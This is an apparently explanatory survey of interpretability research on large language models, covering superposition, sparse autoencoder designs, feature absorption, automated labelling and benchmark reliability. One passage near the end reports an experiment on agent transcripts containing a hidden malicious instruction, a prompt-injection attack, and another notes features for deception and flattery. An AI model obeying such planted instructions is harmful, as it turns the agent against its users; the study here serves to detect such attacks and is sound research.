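# Extracting and Tracing Interpretable Features Across the Layers of Large Language Models

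## Layers, activations and why single neurons were hard to read

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Engineers choose its architecture and training procedure. Training then sets billions of numerical weights, and no one writes down what any of them is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the weights do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts it with behavioural testing, which treats the model as a black box and records only which outputs go with which inputs.

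One widely used approach breaks the network's internal activity into features, which are directions that respond to recognisable concepts such as Korean text or the name of a company. Researchers then trace how features in early layers produce features in later layers and eventually the next word. They turned to features because the older, simpler method of reading the network one neuron at a time repeatedly proved difficult.

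### One prompt, layer by layer

A language model that has learned the relevant fact continues the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used this example in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to illustrate how two older models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), recall facts. Both are transformers, the design behind most language models today.

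The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; this example treats each word as one token. For every token, the model looks up a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The prompt has five such streams, and the prediction comes from the last one, at "by".

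Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head gives the current position and every earlier one a weight, with the weights adding up to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The head then copies a weighted mix of information from those positions into the current stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result back down to the size of the stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a whole layer comes to

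stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have written. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

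After the last layer, the model multiplies one more matrix by the vector above "by" to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2). A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. If "Apple" has the highest logit, it is the most likely next token.

To see what happens in between, Geva and colleagues ran about 1,200 factual prompts through each model, using only prompts that the model completes correctly. They looked first at the last token of the subject ("Music", in the example). They put the stream at that position through the model's own output step, as if the model had to predict a word there, and took the 50 top-scoring tokens. By the later layers, close to half of these tokens were related to the subject; for "Iron Man" they included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". When they switched off ten consecutive early MLPs at that position in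 GPT-2, the share of related tokens fell by about 88%. Switching off attention instead reduced it by less than 30%.

They then blocked the last position from attending to the subject over a window of middle-to-upper layers, which cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words ("is owned") cut it by 35–45%, and did so at earlier layers. So early MLPs probably add facts about the company to the stream at "Music", the stream at "by" receives the information that the question concerns ownership, and attention heads in the upper layers then retrieve "Apple". Other models may recall facts differently. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) locates recall in the MLP layers of Llama models but in the early attention layers of Qwen models.

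This map of layers and positions doesn't show exactly what the early MLPs add at "Music", or which part of them adds it. Researchers needed a smaller unit to find that out.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The obvious unit to interpret is the neuron, one entry in an MLP's hidden layer. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its own fixed direction to the stream, scaled by its activation. An MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

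To learn what a neuron responds to, researchers run a lot of text through the model and see what makes the neuron active. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal neuron that is active at the word "blue", close to zero elsewhere, and able to push the model towards blue-related words when somebody raises its activation by hand. Some neurons come close to this, but most of those that researchers examined in language models did not. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, as this one does. When it is active on a token, an observer cannot tell which of the four set it off, or which of them its effect on later layers belongs to.

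### Three concepts in two dimensions

One explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. The concept's strength is how far the activation vector extends along that direction. In the classic example from word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A concept represented by a single neuron is the special case in which the direction runs along one axis. The axes of the residual stream have no special status, since rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

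The hypothesis has a weak form (some concepts are directions) and a strong form (all of them are). Barez and colleagues consider it a useful approximation, not a universal law. It fits some known cases poorly, such as the days of the week and the months of the year, which in some models lie around a circle and so need two dimensions rather than a single direction.

The superposition hypothesis goes a step further: a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked the idea out and showed it happening in very small networks. A flat plane is enough to see how it works. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, take three arrows of length one, all starting at the same point and spread evenly at 120 degrees. Let them stand for Korean text,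 citations and HTTP requests:

- Korean text: (1, 0)
- citations: (−0.5, 0.87)
- HTTP requests: (−0.5, −0.87)

We can store the active concepts by adding up their arrows. We can then read a concept back by measuring how far the sum extends along its arrow (the dot product) and replacing negative readings with zero, as ReLU does.

| Concepts present | Stored point | Readings (Korean, citation, HTTP) | After ReLU |
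|---|---|---|---|
| Korean text | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Korean text and a citation | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Although three concepts share two dimensions, the reading is exact when only one is present. When two are present, each reads at half its true strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel, and no method of reading can distinguish the result from having no concepts present. This cross-talk is called interference, and it results from fitting in more concepts than there are dimensions. The horizontal coordinate changes with each of the three concepts, so if we treat it as a neuron, it is polysemantic.

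Whether it is worth representing more concepts than there are dimensions depends on how rare the concepts are. Suppose each of three concepts turns up independently on one token in a hundred. Then only about 1% of the tokens that contain any of them contain more than one. If each turned up on every second token, the figure would be 57%. Elhage and colleagues saw the same dependence on rarity when they trained a network to compress five concepts into two dimensions and recover them. The network kept only the two most important concepts when the concepts were frequent, but represented more of them when they were rare.

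Arrows can overlap much less when there are more dimensions. For d arrows of length one in m dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least √((d − m) / (m(d − 1))). This minimum is 0.5 for three arrows in a plane, which matches the overlap above, and about 0.03 for 10,000 arrows in 1,000 dimensions. In the residual stream, the outputs of many neurons must share relatively few dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimated in 2021 that, halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

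Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Two concepts at right angles in a plane do not overlap, but if the pair is rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both, as Shi and colleagues point out. Training can also favour mixed neurons for reasons unrelated to a shortage of space. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on/off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron turns on for only one kind, the model can predict that kind's token with certainty but has a one-in-three chance on the others, for an average loss (the penalty that training reduces) of about 0.8. If it turns on for two kinds, the model has a one-in-two chance on every input and the loss is about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron. Most work on superposition also simplifies by assuming that concepts occur independently,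 as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, whereas in real text they come in clusters.

### From neurons to a larger set of features

If the superposition account is roughly right, the remedy follows. Stop reading the axes, and look for the arrows. Concretely, researchers try to write each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

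where b is a constant offset, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is that feature's activation on the token in question. The list of directions, called a dictionary, has to be longer than the number of neurons, which rules out classical tools such as principal component analysis, since these return at most one direction per dimension.

With a longer list of features, the same vector can be broken down in many ways. In the plane above, the point (1, 0) is one unit of Korean text, but it is also two units of Korean text plus one citation plus one HTTP request, since one unit of each cancels out. Sparsity resolves this by favoring the breakdown with the fewest active features, assuming that any given token involves only a few of the concepts a model represents. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features. Bricken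 and colleagues used one to replace their 512 neurons with 4,096 features, and tried dictionaries of up to 131,072 features.

Some researchers now dispute that neurons are a poor unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons work as well as learned features for tracing how a model reaches its output.

### Describing a feature and showing what it causes

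Suppose a dictionary contains a feature that seems to represent music companies and is active at "Music" in the example prompt. People make three different claims about such a feature, and evidence for one does not establish the next.

The most modest claim is that the feature is active when the concept is present. Testing this means checking, across a wide range of text, that the feature is active on music companies and inactive on everything else. A few striking examples are not enough. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which the top examples for random directions formed a coherent-looking pattern about as often as those for real neurons. Even a perfect description does not show whether the model uses the feature. Many properties of a text can be recovered from the activations of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

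A stronger claim is that one feature helps to activate another, for example that "music companies" at the word "Music" contributes to an "Apple" feature at "by". The fact that the two are often active together is weak evidence for this, since both might be responding to the word "Beats". Because the stream is additive, the contribution along a direct path between two features at the same position is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the overlap between the direction it writes and the direction the later one reads. Contributions through attention or further MLPs are harder to calculate. The calculated total is still a prediction, which can be tested by suppressing the earlier feature while the model runs and checking whether the later one drops by about the predicted amount.

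Another claim is that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour. To test this, researchers either set the feature to zero (ablation) or push the activations along its direction (steering), then measure what happens to the logits or the text. A random push of the same size is a sensible comparison, since any large enough disturbance will change the output somehow. For a sparse autoencoder, this is also a fairly independent check. Bricken and colleagues note that its training doesn't use the features' effects on the output, so training doesn't guarantee that those effects will fit the features' descriptions.

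A neuron can detect a feature of the text yet have little effect on the model's predictions. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment on Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, in which single neurons detected French text. Ablating one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

Interventions can also mislead. Ablating a feature may have no effect even if the model was using it, because other parts of the network can compensate. Steering a feature too hard can push activations outside the range they reach on ordinary text, so a dramatic effect may be weak evidence of what the feature does without intervention. Showing that a feature plays a given part in an ordinary answer requires an account of the pathway that also predicts the results of interventions that weren't used to develop it.

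## How a sparse autoencoder extracts features from one layer

To build a dictionary, researchers first choose a place in the model, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. They run the model over a large body of text and collect the activation vector at that place for every token, which gives them billions of vectors. They then train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rebuild these vectors, without changing the language model. The training doesn't specify which concepts to find, so people work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

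### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations. For feature number i, it measures how far x extends along a direction eᵢ, adds a constant cᵢ and applies ReLU:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The decoder rebuilds the vector as the weighted sum from the previous section:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

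Training adjusts all of these directions and constants to make the following loss small, on average, over the collected vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared error measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The sum of the activations is the sparsity penalty, or L1 penalty, and the number λ sets its weight relative to the error. Without the penalty, training would not favour a sparse breakdown of a vector over the many others. The penalty uses the sum because it changes smoothly, which gives the training algorithm a slope to follow. Penalising the number of active features (L0) would be more natural, but that number changes in jumps and so provides no such slope.

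An SAE can halve its L1 penalty without changing the rebuilt vector by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction it writes. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by fixing every direction at length one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

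A more serious weakness is that the squared error treats all directions in the activation space alike, whether or not later layers use them. A small error in a direction that matters to the output can do more harm than a large one elsewhere. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in some of its SAEs with a short extra round of training that feeds the rebuilt vectors back into the language model and also penalises any change in its predictions.

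### Two concepts in, one concept out

The three arrows from the previous section show what an encoder can get wrong. Korean text points along (1, 0), citations along (−0.5, 0.87) and HTTP requests along (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an SAE has no constants and has found exactly these directions, which it uses in both its encoder and its decoder. Cunningham and colleagues also used the same directions for both.

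Two units of Korean text correspond to the point (2, 0), which gives readings of 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the activations are (2, 0, 0), and the decoder rebuilds the point exactly.

Adding one unit of citation moves the point to (1.5, 0.87). The readings become 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the activations are (1.5, 0, 0). Although the dictionary is perfect here, the encoder leaves the citation feature off and makes the Korean feature too weak. The decoder therefore returns (1.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.75.

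Using separate directions for reading and writing helps only partly. If the encoder reads Korean text along (1, 0.58) and citations along (0, 1.15), it recovers the correct activations of 2 and 1. But for two units of Korean text with one HTTP request, the same encoder gives a Korean activation of 1, which is further from the correct value of 2 than the tied encoder's 1.5. A single weighted sum followed by ReLU can't read every pair correctly. The penalty can also favor leaving out the citation. The loss is 3λ when both concepts are represented exactly and 0.75 + 1.5λ when the citation is dropped, so dropping it gives a lower loss for any λ above 0.5.

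Slower algorithms can search for a better breakdown of each vector. Bricken and colleagues tried several but chose the SAE because it can handle very large datasets and because they worried that a stronger method might recover features the language model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is only about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

### Rules for which features stay on

Even when the right feature is active, the L1 penalty makes its activation too low. If the input contains two units of the Korean-text feature and nothing else, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, where f is the feature's activation. This loss is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2, so with λ at 0.4, the best activation is 1.8 instead of 2. This effect, called shrinkage, occurs because the L1 penalty grows with the size of an activation, although the aim was to penalize only whether the feature is active.

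In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed the L1 penalty. Their TopK rule keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the others to zero, which leaves the squared error as the main training loss. It also lets researchers choose L0 directly instead of tuning λ to reach it. To check for shrinkage, they kept the directions and the choice of active features in trained SAEs fixed and searched for the activations that best reconstructed each vector. These were higher on average than the encoder's own activations for SAEs trained with ReLU and L1, but not for TopK SAEs.

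TopK gives every token the same number of features, regardless of how much there is to represent. BatchTopK fixes only the average number per token across a batch. Suppose the average is two, one token has readings of 5, 4 and 3, and another has 6, 0.3 and 0.1. TopK keeps 5 and 4 on the first token and 6 and 0.3 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest readings overall, so the first token gets three features and the second gets one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this batch-wide selection, because a token's features shouldn't depend on which other tokens are in the batch.

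JumpReLU, the rule used in Gemma Scope 2, gives each feature its own learned threshold. A reading below the threshold becomes zero and a reading above it passes through unchanged. This removes weak readings, many of which may be interference, without shrinking strong ones. The penalty counts active features, and because of the jumps at the thresholds, training uses an approximate slope near each one. McDougall and colleagues penalised departures from a target count and added a second penalty for features that are active too often. When the second penalty was strong enough, no feature was active on more than 10% of tokens.

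None of these rules would recover the citation in the example above, because the tied encoder's reading for it is exactly zero before any rule applies.

Another problem with large dictionaries is that many of their features are never active. If a feature's reading is negative on every input, ReLU always outputs zero. Small changes to the feature's weights then don't affect the loss, so training doesn't adjust them. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features were dead in their dictionary of one million, 35% in the one with four million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million working features.

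Bricken and colleagues revived dead features by periodically resetting them to match inputs that the SAE was rebuilding badly. Gao and colleagues started each feature with the same direction for reading and writing, and added a loss term that trains dead features to predict the error left by the live ones. In their experiments, up to 90% of features died without such measures, compared with 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features with them.

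### Splitting and absorption

Besides adding new concepts, a larger dictionary can split a feature from a smaller one into several more specific features, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits. With 4,096 features there were three. One responded mainly to letters in base64 text and another to digits. The third was puzzling until they decoded the strings it responded to and found ordinary readable text. With 16,384 features there were many more for base64.

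Here splitting revealed a distinction that nobody had thought to look for, and Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary may summarize a larger one. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) see splitting as more of a problem in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. If a feature for punctuation splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, the dictionary no longer has a feature for punctuation, even though the model may use that concept. They cite an experiment in which only about a third of the features in a dictionary twice as large represented new concepts, while the rest represented old ones more sparsely.

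Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature remains but is no longer active on some of the words it should cover. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, a feature for female words was active on "she", "her", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own feature. Anyone who labelled the general feature from its strongest examples would probably miss this exception.

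Some algebra shows why training favours this. Let p and q be perpendicular unit vectors, where p is the direction for female words and q is the direction for whatever is particular to "Lily". If we ignore what is particular to "Mary", its vector is p, and the vector for "Lily" is p + q.

| Dictionary | Feature | Reads | Writes | Activation on "Mary" | Activation on "Lily" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
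| Without absorption | Female word | p | p | 1 | 1 |
| Without absorption | Lily | q | q | 0 | 1 |
| With absorption | Female word | p − q | p | 1 | 0 |
| With absorption | Lily | q | p + q | 0 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly, but the dictionary with absorption needs only one active feature for "Lily", while the one without it needs two. An L1 penalty that accounts for the greater length of p + q is still lower with absorption, at 1.41 instead of 2. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU keep this incentive for absorption because they all reward using fewer features.

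Absorption makes a feature a worse detector and distorts experiments. Ablating the female-word feature in the absorbed dictionary has no effect on "Lily", because the feature is already at zero there and the Lily feature writes the female direction instead. Researchers might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept on that word. *A is for Absorption* (2024) used features for the first letter of a word to measure how often absorption occurs in Gemma Scope, an earlier set of open SAEs from Google. Absorption was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features.

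The pressure toward sparsity can also merge independent concepts that often appear together. With a single "red triangle" feature, the autoencoder can represent a red triangle by activating one feature instead of separate features for "red" and "triangle".

Matryoshka SAEs change the loss to counter this. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 features in which the first 2,048 must rebuild the input on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. The loss is the sum of the five squared errors. Suppose the female-word feature is among the first 2,048 and the Lily feature is not. If the female-word feature failed to fire on "Lily", the first 2,048 features could not represent that the word is female, and their error would rise.

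They compared this design with BatchTopK on a layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with 40 features active per token on average. The absorption rate on the first-letter test was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE, down from 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE used one feature per letter, while BatchTopK spread the same information over three. But the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features from one training run to the next.

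### From a toy model to Claude and GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trace the idea behind sparse autoencoders to Mallat and Zhang, who introduced sparse coding with an oversized dictionary in 1993, and to Olshausen and Field, who proposed in 1996 to learn the dictionary from data. The idea became influential in image processing. Language model researchers' interest grew quickly after two groups published results on small models within weeks of each other in 2023. Within a year, researchers had applied the method to commercial models.

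| Work | Model and place | Features in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues (2023) | Pythia, 70 and 410 million parameters, mainly the residual stream | Twice the stream's dimensions in the main comparison |
| Bricken and colleagues (2023) | One-layer transformer, MLP neurons | 512 to 131,072 |
| Templeton and colleagues (2024) | Claude 3 Sonnet, residual stream at the middle layer | About 1, 4 and 34 million |
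| Gao and colleagues (2024) | GPT-4, residual stream five-sixths of the way up | 16 million |
| McDougall and colleagues (2025) | Gemma 3, five sizes, every layer | 16,000 to 1 million |

Most of the features in the small models represented surface properties of the text. Cunningham and colleagues found features for legal terms, for words beginning with W and for particular uses of the apostrophe. Removing one apostrophe feature lowered the logit of "s", which often follows an apostrophe, more than that of any other token. Bricken and colleagues found features for DNA sequences and for Arabic and Hebrew script. They also found over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical prose.

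The features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model from Anthropic, were more abstract. Templeton and colleagues describe features for famous people, countries, brain science and security flaws in computer code. Many respond to the same concept in several languages, and some also respond to pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, best known from a steering experiment, activates strongly on mentions of the bridge and weakly on other bridges and monuments. Templeton and colleagues also found features for deception and flattery, but they warn against reading much into these, since a model can have a concept of lying without lying.

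How much of a model such a dictionary captures depends on the measure. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs used fewer than 300 active features per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance. Gao and colleagues put their rebuilt vectors back into GPT-4 while it ran and measured how much worse it predicted text. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the performance that GPT-4 loses when its whole residual stream is set to zero, but a model with a blank residual stream is a very weak baseline. By their preferred measure, GPT-4 with the SAE predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

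More computing power reduces the error along a fairly regular curve. But Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that the curve seems to level off above zero. They suggest that part of the activations may not consist of sparse features. Many of the activations they sampled at random from GPT-4 features didn't fit a single clear concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) showed with artificial data that an SAE can rebuild vectors well without finding the concepts that produced them, so a low error doesn't show that the SAE has found those concepts.

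Outsiders can't repeat this work on Claude or GPT-4 because their weights are private. Gemma Scope 2 provides ready-made SAEs for Gemma 3, a family of open models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, each with 16,000 or 256,000 features and a target of 10 or 100 active at a time. For four layers of each model, the release also includes residual-stream SAEs with up to a million features. McDougall and colleagues trained the SAEs with JumpReLU and nested Matryoshka losses, and produced a second version of each for the chat-tuned models.

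Few groups could produce such a collection themselves. It involved about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters, according to Google DeepMind figures quoted in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. The team has nevertheless made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. McDougall and colleagues would rather see people use the existing dictionaries, for instance to debug strange behaviour, than design new kinds of SAE.

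### Features that span more than one token

All of these SAEs process each token separately, which makes long conversations awkward to study. With 100 features active per token, a 500-token reply produces 50,000 activations to look through, many of which concern punctuation or word choice.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from June, describes a simple alternative, which is to average the residual stream over all the tokens in a turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and train an SAE on the averages. A turn then has only as many active features as a single token had before. The researchers tried this on the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, using a large set of real chats.

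In one chat, the user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant incorrectly answered 95. The strongest per-token features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which a person checking the conversation would want to know about.

To compare the two kinds of SAE more widely, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. It chose the turn-averaged features as the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to use the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it was correct 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with per-token ones. Per-token features often correspond to specific words in the turn, so they make it easy to identify even when they reveal little about what happened in it. Both results depend on a model's judgement of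 descriptions, and neither shows whether the features affect what Qwen writes.

An average also hides where in a turn something happened. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, published in July, keep a value for every token but let it fade gradually. If a is a feature's ordinary activation on the current token, its lasting value h is

h(now) = λ · h(previous token) + (1 − λ) · a(now)

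Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, learned separately for each feature, rather than a penalty. An old activation loses half its strength with every token when λ is 0.5, and over about 69 tokens when λ is 0.99. The decoder rebuilds the activation vector from the lasting values.

On Gemma 2 2B, the new SAE explained 73% of the variance, the same as BatchTopK. Most features were fast, and a small minority were slow. Fast features tended to respond to particular words or parts of words, while slow ones followed the general subject. When Luo and colleagues joined passages on different school and university subjects, a simple classifier could identify the current subject from the slowest features almost as well as from features they had chosen using the subject labels.

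They also replayed transcripts in which an AI agent had encountered a hidden malicious instruction. Slow features still reflected the instruction hundreds of tokens later, and shifting Gemma's activations along these features' directions changed its answer when it was asked whether an attack had occurred. But Llama 3.3 70B had written the transcripts, so the experiment shows an effect on Gemma's verdict, not on the agent's actions.

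## Labelling features and testing whether they are real

Training an SAE produces a numbered list of features without names. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes feature 12,314 of an SAE for Pythia 160M. A language model read examples and labelled the feature as active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Even if this label is accurate, a second training run might not find the same feature, and Pythia might not use it. The label's accuracy, the feature's reproducibility and its use by the model therefore need separate tests.

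### From activating text to a label

Researchers usually start labelling a feature as they would a neuron, by reading the passages that activate it most. It also helps to read some that activate it more weakly, since the strongest examples can hide exceptions such as those that absorption causes.

The direction a feature writes gives another clue to its meaning. Multiplying this direction by the model's output matrix estimates roughly how much one unit of the feature would add to each vocabulary token's logit if later layers had no further effect. The feature promotes the tokens with the highest values. These tokens can differ from the text that activates the feature without contradicting it. For example, a feature that is active at "Music" in "Beats Music" might promote "Apple". In early layers, the promoted tokens can be meaningless because many later layers still transform the feature's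 output.

Nobody can read passages for millions of features, so researchers have language models write the labels. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that activated a feature most and asked for a short description. They then gave a second copy of GPT-4o-mini the description and 100 passages. Half of these activated the feature, at varying strengths, and the rest were random passages that did not. The second copy classified each passage as activating the feature or not. The label's score is the share of passages classified correctly, so 0.5 is chance.

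This kind of test is called detection. In a related test, fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activated the feature. Bills and colleagues proposed the original method, simulation, in 2023. In simulation, a model predicts the strength of every activation, and the predictions are correlated with the real values. This takes much more compute than detection or fuzzing.

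### What a label's score misses

Random passages make an easy test. Suppose a feature is active only on the name "Lily", but its label is "female names". The judge correctly predicts that the feature is active on all 50 passages that contain "Lily". If one of the 50 random passages names another woman, the judge wrongly predicts that the feature is active there too. The label still scores 0.99, even though it is wrong about every female name except "Lily".

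The equal split also hides false alarms. Suppose a feature is active in one out of 100 passages of ordinary text, and a judge using its label is right on 90% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones. The label scores 0.9 on the equal split, but on ordinary text only about 8% of the passages the judge picked out would activate the feature.

A low score is also ambiguous, because a feature might follow a clear pattern that the labelling model failed to describe. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, points out that the usual method mixes up the quality of the written explanation with the interpretability of the feature.

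A high score also does not show that the feature reflects anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and trained SAEs on the activations of the randomized models. A language model then labelled 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where they gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector.

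A random network can produce features with good labels because it still processes the same word in roughly the same way each time. If "Lily" always enters as the same vector, random layers will turn it into something recognisable, and an SAE can learn a feature that the label "the word Lily" fits perfectly. Heap and colleagues found a difference that the label scores had not captured when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. The random models' features tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while the trained models' features responded to a wider variety in later layers, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract.

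The result has limits. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the small Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap in their one-layer transformer. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more from trained models than from random ones. Their paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but its current title is narrower, and they write that trained models may well contain features that random ones lack. They recommend running the random comparison routinely. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

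### What SAEBench adds

SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for SAEs, combines label scores with tests that start from a known concept, some of which also intervene on features. Chanin (2026), who helped develop the suite, audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* In one part of the audit, Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, varying only the test's random choices. The last column below gives the smallest difference between scores from two single runs that this noise could not easily explain.

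| Test | Procedure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated labelling | Guess from a label which passages activate the feature | 0.84 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | Find the feature that best detects a concept, such as a profession, and measure its accuracy | 0.72 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL (causal editing) | Swap feature values to change one fact about a subject and leave its other facts alone | 0.71 | 0.004 |
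| Spurious correlation removal, ten features | Ablate features to remove a bias from a classifier | 0.17 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | Ablate features to damage one classifier and spare related ones | 0.09 | 0.083 |

The last two tests did badly in other ways. With 500 features ablated, their scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features and compared them with a perfect dictionary built from those features. Spurious correlation removal ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 SAEs. Chanin advises against using either test.

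The other SAEBench measures are better at telling very different SAEs apart than at comparing similar ones. In a comparison of four Matryoshka variants, Chanin could confidently distinguish differences from chance on only seven of 34 measures, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The most reliable test was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. SAEBench covers more than a label score does, but a small lead on it is weak evidence that a new design is better.

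### Looking for features that researchers planted

No one has a list of the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with the correct number of features and the correct average number active. They counted a true feature as recovered if its direction and the output direction of some SAE feature had a cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors of length one) above 0.8.

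In the easier setting, where all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly, although all three designs explained around 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every vector leaves fewer alternative ways to rebuild it.

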